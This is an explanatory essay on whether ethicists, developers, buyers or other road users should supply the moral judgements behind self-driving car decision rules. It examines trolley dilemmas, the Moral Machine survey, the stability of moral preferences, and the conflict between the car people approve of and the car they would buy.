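# Whose moral judgements should guide AI: ethicists, developers and the public compared

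## Why does it matter whom we ask?

The software that steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car has to divide the road among people whose interests conflict. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist ahead wants room, and giving more space to one road user leaves less for another. A choice that protects one person or interest but leaves another worse protected is a moral trade-off. The car's decision rule is the instruction, weight or constraint by which it chooses between its options. Somebody has to supply the moral judgements behind that rule. The candidates include professional ethicists, the engineers, the people who buy or ride in the cars, and everyone else on the road, and they differ in what they know and what they stand to lose. Other AI systems raise the same question, but most of the research concerns cars.

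### Choices made before the journey

Human drivers often make moral trade-offs without noticing. Goodall (2016) points out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that a driver who moves out of her lane to avoid a jaywalker accepts a little danger for a stranger's sake. She may do this by instinct, but an automated car follows logic that a programmer may have written years earlier.

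That move from instinct to code demands precision. A person can follow the instruction "Slow down near the crosswalk", but a computer needs to be told by how much, from what distance, and how confident it must be that someone on the kerb means to cross. Software that passes cyclists too closely is also a hazard wherever the model is on the road, not just on one driver's commute. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that human drivers settle such conflicts case by case, whereas automated vehicles need the trade-off encoded across the whole fleet. Himmelreich (2018) puts it as "Algorithms become policy" in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars*.

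Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked alongside automotive engineers at Stanford, thinks engineers cannot avoid the choice by having the car imitate human drivers. The decision to imitate is still theirs, and human driving is a poor model. He cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that the Black pedestrians waited a third longer. Leaving out a rule for collisions does not avoid the choice either. Hübner and White observe in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car in an unavoidable collision will do something, and that without an explicit rule, the general set-up of the controls amounts to an implicit one.

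A self-driving car's position in its lane can affect who gets hurt, even though it looks like a purely technical setting. When a car has a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right, moving slightly to the right makes a collision with the truck less likely, which protects the passenger, but makes a collision with the cyclist more likely. On any single journey, there will almost certainly be no collision. But if, to use invented numbers, the shift increases the chance of hitting the cyclist by one in ten million, a fleet that passes cyclists this way a hundred million times a year will hit about ten more of them every year, and no one will be able to identify a moment when somebody decided to hurt them.

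Goodall describes a patent in which an automated car travelling between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, presumably because a crash with it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more. Goodall objects that this shifts risk from one group to another without anyone's agreement.

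Counting total deaths does not settle whether it is acceptable to shift risk from one group to another. In Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, a very large online survey of crash dilemmas, imagines two car models. With one, 80 per cent of the people killed are cyclists and 20 per cent are the car's own passengers; with the other, the shares are reversed. The model that protects its passengers would probably sell better. Even if both models killed the same number of people, someone would still have to choose who bears more of the risk. Koopman and Widen, writing on how safe an automated vehicle must be, accordingly treat limiting the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups as a separate requirement, alongside a favourable balance of risk overall.

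A risk calculation can contain a moral judgement. The risk of a bad event is its magnitude multiplied by its probability. Goodall reproduces an example from a Google patent about a car that is stuck behind a truck and could change lanes to get a better view of the traffic light. Being hit by a large truck has a magnitude of 5,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, which gives a penalty of 1. Losing the view from the camera's current position also has a penalty of 1, with a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent. The software then compares the penalties with the benefit of the better view. Goodall warns that these magnitudes are only illustrations. Sensors and crash records can supply the probabilities, but to set the magnitudes someone has to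 decide how bad it is to hit a pedestrian compared with being hit by a truck.

A simulation in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such weights can matter. A planning program ran through 683 traffic scenarios with three settings, which minimised the risk to the car itself, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. Compared with the setting that considered only the car, the averaged setting raised the car's own computed risk by about 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk for each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The setting that considered only other people produced the worst total because it put so much risk on the car. These are changes in a calculated cost, not in injuries, and the simulated road users did not react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets.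 Still, changing the weights in the simulation moved a noticeable amount of risk between people, with the same vehicle in the same traffic. The averaged setting also rests on a moral premise, that harm to the passenger and harm to anyone else count equally. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that balancing such interests is now mainly the designer's job.

### The trolley dilemma and the case against it

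Public discussion of these choices usually begins with a more dramatic case, the runaway tram in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver cannot stop the tram, but he can choose between a track with five workmen on it and a track with one, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. Foot thought it plain that he should steer towards the one. She then asked why a judge may not also frame and execute an innocent man to save five hostages from a mob. Her answer was that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would injure one person to help others, and Foot argued that the duty not to injure is generally stronger than the duty to help.

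Later philosophers varied the case. In the most famous version, a bystander can pull a switch that diverts the trolley from five people onto one (Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). In another, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people who would pull the switch would not push the man, and philosophers have argued ever since about what, if anything, justifies the difference.

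In the self-driving version, software makes the choice instead of a bystander. In Goodall's example, a car is approaching a tunnel when a child runs out from behind a rock. Braking alone will not slow the car enough. The car can stay on the road and probably kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

Many engineers and a good number of philosophers think such cases are a poor guide to real cars. Goodall lists the usual complaints: the dilemma allows only two options, its outcomes are certain, the car has perfect knowledge of its surroundings, and hardly anyone ever meets such a situation. A real car with enough control to choose whom it hits may well have enough control to avoid hitting anyone. In the tunnel case, it might swerve part of the way, miss the wall, and give the child a chance to jump clear. Davnall (2020), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving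 Car Trolley Problem*, goes further and argues that a real car in such a situation does best to make an emergency stop.

*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) reports a review of manufacturers' publications that found no mention of trolley problems, though several companies discussed difficult "edge cases". One manufacturer, Nuro, said that its driverless vehicles could put people's safety ahead of their contents, but this is an easy case because the vehicles carry no passengers. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) questions why anyone should require cars to solve a problem that human drivers do not consider. It argues that if automation cut road deaths by 90 per cent, it would cut trolley situations by as much, so the ethical course is to deploy the cars soon.

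The dilemma does poorly describe how people die on the road. The first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car was Elaine Herzberg, whom an experimental Uber vehicle struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she crossed the street with her bicycle. Nothing suggests that the software weighed her life against anyone else's. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022), the software apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object.

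But the same crash also shows the limits of the objection. LaCroix adds that the software made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Whatever the reason for that omission, it left one group of people less protected than another long before the car reached Tempe. The best reply to the charge of rarity is that everyday driving involves the trolley's trade-off on a smaller scale. Himmelreich observes that any car moving faster than walking pace will be unable to stop for some child who runs out at the last second, and that walking pace is too slow to be practical. So whoever sets the approach speed for a crosswalk weighs passengers' time against pedestrians' safety. An emergency stop does not remove that choice, because the car's speed before braking already reflects it.

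Suryana and colleagues put a case of this sort to 18 specialists in automated vehicles. A car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for the moment. The car can wait behind the cyclist and make the passenger late, squeeze past within the lane, or break the law to leave a safe gap. No one has to die in this case, and similar situations happen on ordinary roads every day.

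The reply shows that the trade-off is common, but not that an answer to the tunnel case tells anyone how much room to give a cyclist. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would be killed, and people may reasonably accept a small risk to others when they would refuse to accept a certain death. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) questioned almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found that responses to everyday risks differed in important ways from those that earlier researchers had recorded for crashes that were certain to happen. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out another difference between the dilemma and real driving. The bystander at the switch acts alone and at once, whereas many people settle a car's programming in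 advance, with time to confer and to ask others.

### Four groups who might be asked

Ethicists, who work professionally in moral philosophy or applied ethics, have practice in moral argument. They know which distinctions others have tried and what an appealing principle implies when applied consistently. Developers, who design, program or test the system or manage its development, know what it can do. For example, if a philosopher proposes that a self-driving car should treat children with special care, a developer can say how often its sensors mistake a short adult for a child.

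Adopters buy, hire or ride in the car. They know how it feels when the car brakes hard for a plastic bag or sits behind a bicycle for ten minutes. They can also refuse to buy it, and a safer car can't protect anyone if nobody wants it. The system also affects people who don't use it. For a car, these are mainly pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, who bear risk from a machine they did not choose. Their exposure may teach them things that a passenger will miss, such as how a manoeuvre that is safe by the car's calculations can still frighten the person it passes.

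Each of these advantages is only a presumption. Practice in argument might make a person better at defending a prejudice, and technical knowledge might come with a stake in the product. The groups also overlap. An engineer who works on braking software may cycle to the office and take a driverless taxi home, and every passenger becomes a pedestrian after getting out. Asking "developers" or "road users" therefore often means asking the same people in different roles, and their answers may change with the role.

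### Judging well and having a say

There are two different reasons to consult someone. They may judge well, or the decision may be partly theirs. Reliability here means how little a person's judgement changes in response to things that should not matter. Standing means having a claim to be heard on a decision, whether or not they judge well.

We might ask for someone's judgement because it is reliable or because the decision affects them, and these reasons can favour different people. Suppose a town must choose between two routes for a bypass. A planner from another city has compared dozens of such roads, owns no house near either route, and gives the same advice however the council words the question. A resident whose bedroom would overlook one of the routes changes her mind from meeting to meeting and overestimates the noise. The planner is the more reliable judge, but the resident has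 much more standing, because she may have to live beside the road while the planner will go home when the work is done. She keeps that standing even though the planner's advice is steadier, but it doesn't make her estimate of the noise more accurate.

An article in Quartz, a news site, applies the same separation to cars. It compares designers to medical staff, who must recognise the limits of their moral authority however much they know, and concludes that drivers should settle the tunnel case for themselves. The comparison counts against the idea that expertise alone gives someone the right to decide, but it gives weaker support for leaving the decision to the driver. A patient who refuses treatment mostly risks his own life, while the driver's choice also determines what happens to the child.

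Researchers can at least test reliability, though only indirectly. A weather forecaster's predictions can be checked against the weather, but there is no such record for moral trade-offs. LaCroix notes that in morally charged situations there may be no obviously correct answers against which to train or check a system. Some researchers in machine ethics have used survey results in place of correct answers. LaCroix objects that a high score then measures how closely the software matches average opinion, not whether it is right.

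So researchers look for consistency instead. They may tell half their participants that a manoeuvre saves four people out of five, and the other half that it lets one in five die. A difference in approval between the halves is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by describing the same facts in other words. Researchers may also show the switch case before the footbridge case to some people and after it to others, and a difference in judgement between those groups is an order effect.

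If a person approves of a manoeuvre under one description and condemns it under another, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whatever the right answer may be. Failing such a test therefore reveals an error, but passing it is much weaker evidence of good judgement, since someone who always favoured the rich over the poor, in any wording and any order, would also pass. The Moral Machine's respondents did show a fairly strong tendency to spare people of higher social status, which the Behavioral Scientist article calls troubling.

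The test also depends on a prior view of what should not matter. Goodall mentions survey evidence that people judge a killing slightly worse when it involves the use of force. Philosophers will disagree about whether this is a distortion or a response to something morally important about pushing a man to his death, and checking for consistency cannot settle the disagreement. The cleanest tests therefore vary only the wording or the order of the cases, since hardly anyone would offer either as a reason for letting one person die rather than another.

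## What do members of the public say, and how far can the surveys be trusted?

The largest source on what ordinary people want from self-driving cars is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities opened in June 2016. They built it as a game about unavoidable crashes, and it went viral. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

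### How the game works

A visitor sees two possible outcomes after a self-driving car's brakes fail. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills another. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers, and does this for 13 crashes. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a pushchair, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. She can't choose to toss a coin or call the two outcomes equally bad, and everyone in the group that is hit is certain to die.

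Twelve of the 13 crashes test species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two crashes for each. A crash that tests age might set two girls against two elderly women. The software also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether the potential victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The remaining crash is entirely random. Each visit covers only 13 of about 26 million possible crashes, but over millions of visits, young characters are in the swerving car's path or crossing at a red light about as often as old ones, so if visitors still spare the young more often, age must be the reason.

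Awad and colleagues express the influence of each attribute as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, this is the probability that visitors spare the younger group minus the probability that they spare the older group, averaged over everything else that varies. An AMCE of 0 would mean that age made no difference, and an AMCE of 1 that visitors always spared the young. The AMCE for age was 0.49. Because exactly one group survives each crash, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time.

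*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine values. The last column below gives each as an approximate share, converted in the same way.

| Visitors tended to favour | AMCE | Share of crashes in which they did |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Younger over older people | 0.49 | 75% |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
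| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over unfit people | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

These numbers do not show how widely each preference is shared. A share of 75 per cent could mean that every visitor tends to spare the young, or that three quarters of visitors always spare them and the rest never do. "Social status" is also narrower than it sounds, since the main analysis compared only executives with homeless people.

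The values also depend on which crashes the software generated. For the crashes behind the table, the software always set young against old and humans against pets, and never one group of children against another. Awad and colleagues expected that if such evenly matched crashes made up half the data, the values for species, age, gender, fitness and status would fall by half. The value for number would stay the same, and the other three would rise. Sparing people who cross legally would then rank above sparing the young. The table is therefore more reliable for the direction of people's preferences than for their order of importance.

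Because the crashes were random, the researchers could compare individual characters. Visitors were most inclined to spare the baby, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They were least inclined to spare the cat, followed by the criminal and then the dog.

Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

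### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They calculated how far each country lay above or below the international average on each attribute, then grouped countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America plus France and some places with French influence.

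Visitors from the Eastern cluster had much weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status, while those from the Southern cluster had much stronger ones. Southern visitors also had a stronger preference than others for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The preference for sparing pedestrians was similar across the three clusters, as was the preference for sparing people who cross legally.

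These are mostly differences of degree. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) applies the country data to robots that run on language models. It scores each country's preferences from 0 (the weakest of any country) to 1 (the strongest). On saving more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means that its visitors had the weakest preference for saving more people among the 117 ranked countries, not that they were indifferent to the number of deaths.

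Some of the differences correlate with countries' circumstances. Visitors from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for sparing the larger group. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and visitors from more unequal countries favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the causes, but they suggest that regular contact with inequality may affect people's moral preferences. If so, a carmaker that adapted its cars to local opinion would be building a local injustice into how the cars behave.

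Paulo and colleagues note that some critics object to asking laypeople to make life-and-death decisions at all. Even someone who accepts the idea needs to know whether the right people answered, whether the questions influenced their answers, and whether those answers were considered views or quick reactions.

### Who answered

The visitors selected themselves. About 70 per cent were male, and most had gone to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues accept that such a sample may not match any country's population, and they advise policymakers not to treat its responses as final. They add that the sample probably resembles the tech-savvy people who will adopt self-driving cars first, but this defence is weakened because the cars also put other people at risk.

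To see how much the imbalance mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The strong preferences hardly changed, and only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers moved noticeably. This method assumes that people who play an online game about car crashes think like demographically similar people who don't. The researchers also applied it only to the United States.

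The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) provide better evidence in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, recruited to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, although older people remained somewhat under-represented. About half had to choose between two kinds of victim, as in the Moral Machine. They had the same preferences as Moral Machine users, by even larger majorities: 99.6 per cent would save more lives rather than fewer, 96.1 per cent would save children rather than elderly people, and 87.7 per cent would save women rather than men. One likely reason for the larger majorities is that these participants considered one attribute at a time, whereas a Moral Machine crash mixes several.

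Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann, in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, also reproduced most of the Moral Machine's results in a laboratory. An experiment with only 34 participants is weak evidence about any population, but it does suggest that the results do not depend on people playing unsupervised at home.

Self-selection therefore doesn't explain the direction of the main preferences, at least in two rich English-speaking countries. It is a more serious problem for comparisons between countries. Some countries had barely more than 100 respondents, and the people who find such a website may be more unusual in one country than in another. However, Awad and colleagues found that the more a country differed from the United States in a separate survey of cultural values, the more its visitors' answers in the Moral Machine differed from those of Americans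 (the correlation was 0.49), which pure noise would not produce. But visitors can share their country's culture and still be younger, richer and more often male than the rest of its population, so the exact scores are less reliable than the broad pattern.

### What happens when people can choose equality

Bigman and Gray suspected that the Moral Machine could not detect a wish for equal treatment, because every choice it offers favours somebody. They gave the other half of their participants a third option, which was to treat both groups' lives equally. When the choice was between children and elderly people, 77.3 per cent chose equal treatment, 22.2 per cent wanted the car to save the children, and 0.5 per cent wanted it to save the elderly people. In the question about gender, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

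However, the wording made the third option attractive. The other two mentioned killing and this one did not, so some participants may have thought nobody would die. In their published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that one could just as accurately describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately.

Bigman and Gray had tried to deal with this problem in a second study of 843 Americans. They reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. With this wording, 61.1 per cent wanted the car to ignore age, and 38.8 per cent wanted it to save the young. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent wanted it to spare the law-abiding.

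When the groups differed in size, however, most participants in both studies preferred to save more people, even though they could choose equal treatment. The share choosing equal treatment fell from 39.7 per cent in the first study to 17.9 per cent in the second, where 81.6 per cent wanted the car to save more lives. The studies used different samples as well as different wording, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

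In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two cars. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Almost 90 per cent chose the first car.

These results change how the Moral Machine's figure for age should be read. Hardly anyone in any of the surveys wants a car to save the elderly at the expense of children. People largely agree that a car should favour the young if it takes age into account, but they disagree about whether it should take age into account at all. A German government commission had already said in 2017 that it should not. A forced choice shows only which group people favour. Bigman and Gray illustrate this with a thought experiment about race. If the Moral Machine had made people choose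 between Black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

Awad and colleagues replied that visitors could have expressed a wish for equality by ignoring age themselves. If enough of them had always let the car go straight on, for example, the AMCE for age would have been near zero. This is true, and the result shows that many visitors did respond to age when they had to choose. But people may use a feature to break a tie without wanting a rule to include it. A doctor who must choose between two equally sick patients might reluctantly choose the younger one and still oppose a hospital policy that ranks patients by age.

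Their stronger reply came from previously unpublished data. After the 13 crashes, visitors could adjust nine sliders. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant treating them equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for the law-abiding remained strong. For gender, fitness, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course, the most common position was the midpoint. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status. Visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the crashes, but most often set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues concluded that the crashes may have revealed an implicit bias that the same people would not want a car to act on.

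Paulo and colleagues object that people may not like to contradict themselves. Each slider started at a position the software had estimated from the visitor's own choices, so someone who had repeatedly spared children found it already set towards the young. Many visitors still moved it closer to the middle, which left a somewhat weaker preference for children.

Awad and colleagues had also looked separately at the sliders that people had moved, and found much the same pattern. The pattern therefore can't be explained simply by people leaving the sliders where they started, though those who moved a slider may not have moved it far. The results for the status slider suggest that earlier answers had limited influence, since that slider also started from people's own choices and they still tended to set it to equality. But the slider users were volunteers too, and unlike Bigman and Gray's participants,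 they had just spent several minutes deciding whom to kill. It remains unclear whether most people want a car to take age into account.

It is also unclear what people mean by equality. Paulo and colleagues distinguish a car that ignores personal features and stays on course from one that picks its victims at random. Participants who chose "equally" may have had either in mind. If the groups differed in size, a random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, yet only 0.3 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted a car to save fewer people rather than more. Some participants might not have chosen "equally" if the researchers had explained that a random choice could have this result.

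The missing option still matters because researchers continue to use the forced-choice data as a record of human values. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) rates language models by the distance between their nine AMCEs and the human ones. On that measure, a model that treated homeless people and executives alike would be 0.35 away from the human value for status, so it would score worse for doing what most people seem to want. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the same data to test methods of collective decision-making. It treats each country as a voter, with moral weights estimated from the choices of residents who had no option to choose equal treatment.

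### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

In the game, as in the trolley dilemma, outcomes are certain and knowledge is perfect. Awad and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. An engineer therefore can't use an AMCE to work out how much extra risk to a passenger is acceptable to protect a cyclist.

The differences between countries may not carry over to such questions either. In Krügel and Uhl's survey of everyday driving risks, answers were very similar from country to country. An engineer deciding how close a car may pass to a bicycle should give that study much more weight than the three clusters.

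Changing how a question is asked can even reverse a preference. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies on trolley-style dilemmas, with 719 participants in total. They found that people could switch which of two acts they rated as more moral when asked in a different but logically equivalent way. A preference is therefore more credible if it appears under several methods. The preference for saving more lives appears in the forced choices, on the sliders and in both of Bigman and Gray's studies with a third option. The preferences for women, fit people and people of higher status mostly disappear once people can choose equal treatment.

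### Would people give the same answer again?

Even when a survey puts a fair question to a representative sample, people's answers may reflect a passing mood. The Moral Machine can't be used to measure how often this happens, because it has 26 million possible crashes and hardly anyone sees the same one twice. The most detailed evidence comes from asking laypeople which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney.

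In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients, who could differ in eight ways, such as how much they used to drink, how many children depended on them and how many years of life a transplant would add. Six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features so that participants would not recognise the repeated pairs.

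On average, participants departed from their own more common answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. A person who tossed a coin every time would do so about 35 per cent of the time. The answers were therefore far from random, although on the hardest pairs the rate was more than half what coin-tossing would produce. The rate may be higher in the general population, because more than 800 others who had passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

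The instability is concentrated in hard cases. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had earlier put similar choices to two smaller groups, of 30 and 82 people, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs where more than 90 per cent of participants agreed, individuals in the larger group repeated their own answers about 99 per cent of the time, but on pairs that divided participants, individuals changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. Accidental clicks do not explain these changes, because when a window asked people in the larger group to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

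People also change their minds about trolley cases. In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), participants rated whether someone should act in a series of sacrificial dilemmas, then rated them again about a week later. About half of the ratings changed at least slightly, and 14 per cent changed enough that the participant no longer held the earlier judgement.

If the same pattern holds for cars, the wish to save more lives is probably stable, because so many people share it, while opinions about age are likely to be less stable. Instability also distorts an average less than an individual's record. If some people switch at random from sparing the child to sparing the pensioner, and others switch the other way, the changes largely cancel out across millions of answers. They make the AMCE smaller but do not reverse its sign.

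A system that learns one person's values has no such protection. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices and tested it on choices left out of its training. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people for whom both stayed steady.

It is harder to say which answer should count when someone gives two different ones. Many of the steadier participants relied increasingly on the one feature that mattered most to them. Their early answers are the better guide if they were getting tired and taking a short cut, but the later ones are better if they were working out what they cared about. The least steady participants kept considering many features but changed how much weight they gave each.

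Carelessness does not seem to fully explain why people changed their answers, because answers were less stable on pairs that people found difficult, and slightly less stable when people took longer to decide. Someone who hesitates between two patients and chooses differently on different days may have thought more seriously than someone who always picks the younger one. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell a change of mind from noise by looking at choices alone, and should also ask people for their reasons.

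## Do buyers and other road users want different things?

Visitors to the Moral Machine were asked what a self-driving car should do, but not whether they would ride in it. Three of its researchers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, had already asked Americans both questions. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), they found that people tended to approve of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save a larger group, but would rather buy one that protected its passenger.

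### Approving of one car and buying another

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of 1,928 people in total. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. The surveys described crashes in which a car could save pedestrians only by killing someone else, usually its own passenger. The researchers call a car "utilitarian" if it minimizes deaths, even if its passenger dies as a result.

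In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. The second survey asked 451 people about crashes with between one and 100 pedestrians. When the car could save one pedestrian by killing the passenger, 23 per cent approved, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians until it matched the level in the first survey.

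The third survey added questions about buying. Its 259 participants imagined themselves in the car, in some versions with a co-worker or a family member. Even with a family member on board, they rated the morality of sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of a 100-point scale on average. Asked how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, they gave a median answer of 19 out of 100 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 for one that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

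The 76 per cent and the 19 come from different people who had different crashes in mind, so the difference between them is not meaningful. But the third survey alone shows a conflict, since its participants leaned towards the sacrifice as a moral matter and still preferred the protective car, although they were not very keen on that one either.

The fourth survey separated the two questions most clearly. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several crash programs, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and finally by how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. The program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying one, so people wanted others to have this car more than they wanted it themselves.

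The people surveyed did not spend any money on a car, and in 2015 few are likely to have ridden in a self-driving one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the results describe opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last. The basic pattern has appeared elsewhere, though. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) cites a study by Liu and Liu whose participants were more willing to use cars that protect their passengers, and to pay extra for them.

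### Why it is a collective action problem

Buyers' preference for their own safety matters more because their choice of car also affects other people. Suppose that Anna and Ben each own a self-driving car and also walk around the same town. In this invented example, a protective car gives its owner a 1 in a million chance each year of dying as a passenger, and gives the other person a 5 in a million chance of dying as a pedestrian. A utilitarian car puts both risks at 2 in a million. The table shows each person's total risk, in chances per million, from riding in their own car and walking near the other person's.

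| | Ben buys a utilitarian car | Ben buys a protective car |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna buys a utilitarian car** | Anna 4, Ben 4 | Anna 7, Ben 3 |
| **Anna buys a protective car** | Anna 3, Ben 7 | Anna 6, Ben 6 |

Anna lowers her own risk by 1 if she buys the protective car, whatever Ben buys, and the same is true for Ben. If both therefore buy protective cars, each faces a risk of 6, compared with 4 if both had bought utilitarian cars. Anna can't fix this alone, because her risk would rise to 7 if only she switched to a utilitarian car.

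The obvious remedy is a law requiring everyone to have the utilitarian car, which would cut Anna's total risk from 6 to 4. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that whether a safety measure is in someone's interest depends on the risks when the decision is made, not on how things turn out. A traveller who takes a plane because it is safer than a boat has chosen prudently even if the plane crashes. By the same reasoning, the law is in Anna's interest even if she later dies in a crash that she would have survived in the protective car.

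Participants disliked the idea of such a law. In the fifth survey, 376 people considered a human driver or a computer that could save one or ten pedestrians by sacrificing the person in the car. They rated the sacrifice as highly moral whether the human or the computer made it, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing to make it compulsory for software than for human drivers, but average support for compulsion was below the midpoint in every version. In the sixth survey, 393 people imagined riding alone, with a family member or with their own child. Even when they imagined riding alone and the car could save ten pedestrians, they tended to reject government regulation. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 out of 100 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one.

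Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry that a mandate could increase deaths. Suppose human-driven cars cause 10 deaths a year per million cars, protective self-driving cars cause 6, and utilitarian ones cause 4. Without a mandate, everyone buys the protective car. With a mandate, some people switch to the utilitarian car and the rest keep driving themselves. If more than a third keep driving, the mandate increases deaths.

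This is a serious argument for caution, but it depends on people acting on their survey answers, which they gave just after imagining their own deaths. A real buyer would also consider price, comfort and the overall chance of a crash, and might hardly think about the rule for unavoidable collisions.

The example also leaves some people out. Anna and Ben each ride and walk, so the law benefits them both. A neighbour without a car gains nothing from protective cars and bears a risk of 5 from each of them instead of 2. A commuter who never walks would be safest if every car protected its passengers, so the law would make him worse off. Anna and Ben need a way to coordinate, but the neighbour and the commuter have opposing interests.

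### What people say when they are given a role

A buyer might admit that the utilitarian car is morally better and still refuse to buy it. People's view of what is moral might also change with their role in the crash, which would be more troubling. Researchers test this by assigning participants roles at random.

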